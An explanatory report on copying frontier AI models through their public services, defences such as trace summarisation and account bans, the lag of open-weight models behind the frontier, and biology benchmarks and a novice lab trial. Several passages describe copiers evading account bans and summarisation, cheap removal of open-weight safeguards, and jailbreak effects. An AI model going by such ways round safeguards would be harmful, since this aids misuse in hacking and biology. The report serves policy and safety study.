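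Hartman and colleagues write that distilled models often lose the safety training of their teachers, citing Jahan and Sun (2025) and Shi and colleagues (2026). Their own experiments concern reasoning. A researcher could isolate the effect of distillation by training one copy of a model on a teacher's traces and another copy on similar material from elsewhere, then counting how often each refuses. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes such a comparison.

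The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This fits Anthropic's warning, but the model could also lack safeguards because Moonshot never trained them in. The tests did not cover biology.

A student model cannot learn a dangerous answer from a teacher that refuses to give it. On a test of writing software exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's classifiers had removed advanced hacking. The institutes tested the American models with such outer safeguards switched off, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could hardly have reached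 or copied. The Decoder's guess is reasonable, but a simpler explanation is the usual lag of open models, which the British institute had already estimated at four to seven months. The new scores fit that estimate.

The same reasoning would apply to the narrow range of biology that Anthropic blocks, but blocking may not be enough. Anthropic says, without giving data, that its research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task.

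Copying a closed model through its public service could plausibly transfer some biology troubleshooting ability. The s1 student model improved a little in science after training on reasoning traces from a mostly mathematical pool. Troubleshooting an ordinary experiment uses the same general reasoning, plus everyday biology that a narrow filter would probably let through.

### How much copying explains

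Anthropic claimed in February that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

Lambert accepts that copying helps but does not consider it a crucial factor. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax he assumed between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange:

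- 16.4 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 164 billion tokens
- 16.4 million exchanges × 25,000 tokens = 410 billion tokens

Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a tenfold increase would be very reasonable. He concluded that the copied material could meaningfully improve a model.

The September figures weaken the part of Lambert's argument that depends on volume. DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Under Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although much of that may have been unsuitable for training.

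His other arguments do not depend on volume. Outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which outputs help is a research problem in itself. In his later article, Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model. Developers also use copied traces only at the start, to get a model reasoning in roughly the right way. They then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own attempts. As developers spend more on that stage, copying accounts for less of the final result.

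Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model into Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic said in September that the Moonshot requests it examined went overwhelmingly to Opus, which does little to support Kratsios's accusation.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that not every Chinese developer needs to distill closed models. It says that blocking the practice would set some developers back temporarily and hurt independent companies most, because large technology firms have plenty of their own data.

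DeepSeek's own comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning is the best public evidence that copying can matter a great deal. But the student in that experiment was fairly small and learned from complete traces. A large model trained on whatever its developer could extract from a closed service might gain much less. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but again it gives no figures. The effort these companies allegedly made suggests that they expected a real benefit, but it is weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

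Only the accused developers could settle the question, by training the same model with and without the copied material. Until one of them publishes the results of such a test, the most reasonable position seems to be Lambert's, that copying probably saved some companies time on particular skills but they still had to do most of the work.

Lambert also says copying should help most when a model enters a new field where American developers are far ahead, and he gives a physics benchmark as an example. Biology troubleshooting could be another such case, but a developer would first need many good questions about failed experiments. He says finding the questions is often the hardest part.

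### Defences and their costs

Anthropic looks for accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. It tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, and it shares information about such campaigns with OpenAI and Google. It has not published how much copying this prevents. When it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group. The growth in detected exchanges since February could mean more copying, better detection or both. These measures also burden honest users. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it has tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. A scientist who runs the same test thousands of times may also look suspicious.

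Summarising the traces makes them less useful for training but has not stopped copying altogether. Anthropic reports that most of one developer's attempts to obtain full traces failed, but that the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Hartman and colleagues note that summaries can also introduce false statements and obscure important steps. A biologist with a failed experiment can use those steps to judge whether the model's diagnosis makes sense.

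A third approach is to show a trace but alter it so that it teaches badly. Hartman and colleagues describe this as a contest between the model's provider and the copier:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{B}} \; \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(A(\tilde{D});\, x\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is the set of altered traces, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains the alterations the provider permits, for example only those that stay close to the model's normal writing. $A$ is the copier's training method, chosen from the available methods $\mathcal{F}$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the trained student's error on a question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over all questions. The copier picks the method that minimizes this average error, and the provider picks the traces that make that minimum as large as possible.

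Earlier methods changed the teacher's word choice throughout the trace. One often produced ungrammatical sentences and endless repetition, and another made traces jump between topics. Hartman and colleagues instead let the teacher finish, then delete a limited number of influential sentences from the trace without changing the final answer. They start with sentences that express doubt, plan the next step or check the previous one.

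In the paper's experiments, deleting sentences from the teacher's reasoning consistently made distillation less effective on three sets of reasoning problems. The teachers had 7 and 12 billion parameters and the students between 1 and 3 billion, so the result may not hold for a large developer with millions of traces. The paper also cites evaluations in which the benefit of such defences depended on the task and the copier's budget. Deleting more sentences gives more protection but makes the damage easier to notice. Honest readers also lose information, because the deleted sentences often show where the model was unsure.

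Classifiers that block dangerous topics can also protect against copying. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. This is a single case, reported by the company whose product it makes look good, but it suggests that a skill blocked in one model can still be copied from a less guarded model that has it.

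A developer can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But withholding a model keeps it from honest customers too, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling programmers access to its models. None of these measures protects a teacher model with public weights, since anyone can run it privately and record all its reasoning.

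## Open-weight reasoning releases since 2025 and their distance from the frontier

An ability spreads most freely once a developer publishes the model's weights, whether the developer copied the ability from another model or developed it independently. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. Since then, several companies, most of them Chinese, have released open-weight reasoning models that compete with the best closed ones.

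| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Unrestricted |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Conditions for large businesses |
| July 2025 | Qwen3, reasoning version | Alibaba | 235 billion | Unrestricted |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | About 120 billion | Unrestricted |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Conditions for large businesses |
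| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – | – |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Conditions for large businesses |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | MIT (unrestricted) |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | – | – |
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (after a delay) | Z.ai | – | – |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion | – |
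| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Conditions for large businesses |

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested many of these models. In its tests, R1 answered 72.6 per cent of GPQA's science questions correctly, and GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 per cent about a year and a half later. The leading closed models of mid-2026 scored between 91 and 96 per cent.

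Some releases in the table did not set a new record. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gpt-oss scored five points lower on it than the Qwen3 model Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. The most capable models are also not always the most downloaded. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but after a month it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

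The licences mostly concern commercial use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has an MIT licence, which lets companies download the model and use it commercially (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it earns over $20 million a year and sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that very large products must display the model's name. TechInformed notes that, for Kimi K3, such conditions do not apply to internal use, so they would hardly affect someone running a private copy.

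### How researchers measure lag

To measure lag, a researcher gives an open-weight model a test and looks for the oldest closed model that did at least as well:

$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score and its own release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model on the index, had 60. The lag for a score of 60 can't be calculated until some open-weight model reaches it, so a short lag can coexist with a large gap in ability.

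In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven points on its own index. Its newer estimate, covering releases since January 2026, is four months, or eight points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models vary around that average. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap, so a lag calculated from one model is only a rough figure.

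CAISI's method comes from school exams in which pupils have answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and looks for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800 points for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 extra points on CAISI's scale multiply a model's odds of success on a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task whose difficulty equals V4 Pro's ability, V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of success and GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93 per cent.

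### Why the estimates differ

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results showed it on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included two whose questions are not public. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. V4 Pro scored 46 to GPT-5.5's 79 on a private test of abstract reasoning, and 44 to 78 on a private software test. Public questions can end up in training data, and a developer can also tune a model towards well-known tests without copying any questions. Mathematics scores are also near the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

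Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, and that Kimi K3's unevenness looks to him like tuning for benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit his suspicion.

Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of command-line work, just behind the 66.4 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5, a model about a month older. Taken at face value, these scores would put the lag at little more than a month. But results can depend heavily on who runs the tests, and news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that nobody had independently checked the scores when Moonshot announced the model in October.

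Estimates of the lag also vary with the skill tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks that measure particular skills, and on simulated computer networks that require a long series of steps. Open-weight models were further behind on the networks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

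GLM-5.2 took part in most of these comparisons, so its results show how far the answer can move for a single model:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

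AISI warns that its figures cover only hacking and show nothing about other abilities. This matters for biology because people often quote "four to seven months" as if it described open-weight models in general. Hacking is also unusual in that a program can check most attempts automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Few biology problems can be checked this way.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's overall average rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch's measure, was six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of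 half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection depends on a few recent models, and Epoch AI's figures do not show open-weight models catching up.

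Nearly all independent estimates of how far the strongest open-weight models lag behind the frontier fall between three and eight months. The results of CAISI's private tests are a reason to favor the longer end of that range. All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the ability for some time before that.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

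Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed three weeks later, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. For the ability tests, it used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

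| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

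GLM-5.2 was within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench. SWE-bench Verified uses public problems from well-known programs, so a model may have seen them in training. PortBench is CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. Training on public problems may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also involve different work. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

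The gap in science was small. Both science tests include biology, but their questions have short or multiple-choice answers and do not involve diagnosing a failed experiment.

CAISI also used a private set of questions to test how readily GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions about biology. Other AI models judged whether each response fully complied, and CAISI measured detail by counting how many of the keywords expected for that question appeared. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American models, and it gave more detailed responses than the American models did. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

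This time CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on and GLM-5.2 with none, as it would be if someone ran a private copy. The results therefore compare what users of each model would encounter, but they do not separate the effect of Z.ai's training from that of the classifiers around the American models.

The biology test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy. If a baker asked why a loaf came out flat, an answer that mentioned yeast, temperature and rising time would contain the expected keywords even if it gave the wrong cause. A high score therefore shows that a model will discuss a subject at length, but its answers could still badly mislead a user.

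CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, so it describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and reported their results on 23 July, before the weights were due, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

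Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on the test of writing software exploits. The institutes found that the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

They also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

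The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the exploit test alone.

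Kimi K3 lagged well behind on average, but in one of ten attempts it did what only a few closed models had managed before. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about a model's best attempt than its average. In a laboratory, though, each attempt uses materials and perhaps takes weeks, so a model that is right one time in ten would help much less.

### Large models on server clusters

Not everyone can run every open-weight model, because running one at a useful speed requires a computer with enough memory to hold its weights. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, but they can round it to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. CAISI ran a one-byte version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use the same version for its own customers.

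For Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per weight, the sum is:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 1 byte = 2,800 gigabytes
- 2,800 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = 19.9, or 20 chips

The chip in this example is Nvidia's H200, one of the types CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Servers usually hold eight of them, so the model would need three servers. At half a byte per weight, it would need ten chips, in two servers.

Like most of the largest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but the computer still has to keep all the weights ready because the next token may use different ones. A computer with less memory could keep most of them on a disk, but each answer would take a very long time.

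A long conversation also takes up memory, though newer designs have reduced how much. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes for each token it has read. A million tokens would take 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 552 gigabytes for the weights if each is stored in one byte.

A user can rent the hardware. DeepSeek's R1 paper assumed a price of $2 an hour for an older type of chip, and at that rate 24 chips would cost $48 an hour. H200s may cost more, but a small company or a well-funded group could afford them for a while. Either would still need someone who can set up a model across several servers, and the rental company would have a record of its customer.

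Most people use a model that someone else already hosts. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash outside busy hours, so a 10,000-token answer costs about half a cent. DeepSeek (2026) also offers help to companies that want to host the model at scale and have about 2,000 chips, which is enough to serve many customers at once and far more than a single user needs.

A host can also replace one model with another. From 14 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) sent every request for V4 Pro on its own service to V4.1 Flash. Anyone with a copy of V4 Pro's weights could still run the model.

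### Small models on one machine

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 is small enough for a home computer. At half a byte per weight:

- 32 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes

These weights fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which many people buy for games, with room left for the conversation. After downloading the model, the owner can run it without a hosting service or an internet connection.

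Small models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, compared with three or four months for the best open-weight models of any size. A new ability might therefore appear first in a model that needs a hosting provider or a cluster, and some months later in one that fits on a single machine.

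The delay could be longer for biology than for mathematics, since the small models distilled from R1 reproduced its reasoning habits better than its knowledge. Someone who added a search tool to supply the missing knowledge would have to go online, and the search company could see the model's queries.

Even large open-weight models have trouble recognising what they do not know. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly, among the best results for an open-weight model. It still ranked near the bottom overall, according to Tom's Hardware, because it tended to answer wrongly when it should have declined to answer. A beginner could spend weeks following a wrong answer that an experienced biologist might catch.

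## How well open-weight models troubleshoot biology

The estimates of a three-to-eight-month lag come mostly from hacking, software, mathematics and general knowledge. Open-weight models could be further behind in diagnosing failed biology experiments, because this requires more factual knowledge than mathematics does and sometimes involves interpreting an image of the result. Written tests can measure that gap, but laboratory trials are needed to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance in the lab.

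### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 expert virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article by people involved in the testing, many questions came from niche problems the virologists had faced in their own experiments. Many include an image, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The test mainly covers methods that could be used for medicine or for harm, but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

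The developers also gave each virologist questions from their own speciality that they had not written or reviewed. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than about 95 per cent of them on the questions each had answered. GPT-4o, which does not write a long reasoning trace, did better than 53 per cent of them, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did better than 89 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps with troubleshooting, although GPT-4o and o1 also differ in other ways.

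The VCT is much harder to guess than GPQA because a model or person has to select all the correct options. If a question has five options and any combination of them could be right, a random guess succeeds one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. An average of 22.1 per cent is therefore better than guessing on the VCT, though it would be worse than guessing on GPQA.

The virologists who did so poorly still get experiments to work. In a laboratory they can run a control, ask a colleague or try again next week. The test measures the narrower skill of recognising the causes of an unfamiliar failure from a short description, so a model with twice the experts' score is not twice as good a virologist.

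In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filter switched off. It scored 52.0 per cent on the VCT, beating every other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat all the experts.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score (%) | Questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
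| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images | 52.0 | 0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2 | 0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7 | 0.1 |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.5 beat every expert on these tests too, except for one person who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions.

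Older biology tests are becoming less useful. By April 2025 o3 had scored 78 per cent on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures on which human experts average 79. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, the kind of exam-scoring method CAISI uses, to tests of dual-use biology. They found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

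CAISI's formula shows why easy tasks stop being useful. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding at a task, the information that the task provides about the model's ability is:

$$I = p(1-p)$$

A model's success rate multiplied by its failure rate is 0.25 when it succeeds half the time, but only about 0.02 when it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A test full of easy questions will therefore make an open-weight model look almost equal to frontier models whether or not it is. GLM-5.2's near tie with the leading closed models on GPQA may partly be due to this, since all of them scored above 90 per cent.

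### Ability and willingness

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have answered. The evaluator can count the refusal as a wrong answer or leave the question out. If a model answers $c$ out of $N$ questions correctly and refuses $r$ of them, the two possible scores are:

$$\text{raw score} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{corrected score} = \frac{c}{N-r}$$

Suppose a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right. Its raw score is 7 per cent, and its corrected score, which excludes refusals, is 70 per cent. The raw score is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. The corrected score is meant to measure ability, but it depends on only ten questions, and the model may have refused the harder ones. In SecureBio's results, Claude Opus 4 similarly refused over 90 per cent of the questions about human pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5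 on the few it answered.

Refusals can also be incomplete. On one computer-based design task, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23 per cent of the time, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

Refusals complicate any comparison with open-weight models, which tend to refuse less, because a weaker model that refuses less can give its user more correct answers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, made the same point when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". For example, a closed model that could answer 80 per cent of a set of 100 questions but refused half of them at random would give its user 40 correct answers. An open-weight model that could answer only 60 per cent but refused none would give 60.

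Some tests, such as BioTIER, measure only whether a model is willing to answer, so a model could do well on BioTIER without being able to diagnose a failed experiment. SecureBio's experts wrote prompts for it that a model should refuse for everyone, prompts that a model should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless prompts near the boundary that a model should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten major developers.

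### Results for open-weight models

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in hacking and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions.

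SaferAI therefore measured both ability and willingness. A lag of a few months in biology would match the general estimates, but it would not show how GLM-5.2 compares with a human expert or how much of its result came from troubleshooting.

The American research organisation RAND evaluated several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was easy and cheap. "Quite comparable" is loose enough to describe a model two months or ten months behind the frontier.

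RAND has also studied agents, which are models that run programs and use tools over many steps. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could carry out initial interactions with specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise needed to use it. Operating software differs from biology troubleshooting because the agent can see an error message and try again within seconds.

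The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) discusses a RAND test of agents that included DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, and calls the open-weight models "scarily good" at the tasks. Anthropic's models refused most of them, so the test gave little evidence of their ability. Grok did worst, mostly because of a simple misunderstanding about hardware that a human user could easily have cleared up. A ranking of models can therefore reflect something other than knowledge of biology.

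*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese institute Shanghai AI Lab, includes biological and chemical risks among the seven areas it assesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment under the same title in February 2026.

Of these evaluations, the VCT comes closest to measuring troubleshooting. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight and closed models, so every open-weight model it had tested by April 2026 scored below 52.0 per cent. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss also include a set of troubleshooting questions called TroubleshootingBench.

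The pace of progress at the frontier gives a rough idea of how far below GPT-5.5 the best open-weight models might be:

- 52.0 − 43.8 = 8.2 points gained between o3 and GPT-5.5, in about 12 months
- 8.2 points ÷ 12 months = about 0.7 points per month
- A lag of three to eight months = about two to six points

If open-weight models lag about as much in biology as in other fields, the best ones would trail the frontier by only a few points on the VCT. They would also have passed o3, which is now about a year and a half old, and would do better than nearly all the experts.

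This estimate could overstate what open-weight models can do. They may store fewer of the necessary facts, and those that cannot read images can attempt only the text questions, which SecureBio scores separately. But even with a lag of a full year, the best open-weight models would be near o3's level.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI Frontiers argues that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". A few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions can use a language model. The argument depends on how much of a virologist's skill a person gains from the model.

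*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

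The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. The researchers blocked the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

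Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure, completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

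More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimates each person's general skill from their results across tasks, and uses the results from each task to help estimate the effect of AI on the others. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive.

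If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task with only the internet, this estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with AI, though the number could plausibly be from 15 to 52. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

To measure partial progress, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For every step except finishing the DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not finish them within eight weeks.

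The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. When planning it, the researchers expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI made no difference, but it is better evidence against the very large effects some people feared from models that outscore experts.

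### Why good answers did not finish the experiments

In a test question, someone has already noticed the problem and described it correctly. In the bread example, a question might mention that the yeast foamed and that the kitchen was cold, which nearly gives away the answer. A beginner might tell the model only that the loaf came out flat. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests like the VCT in technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask or which details matter.

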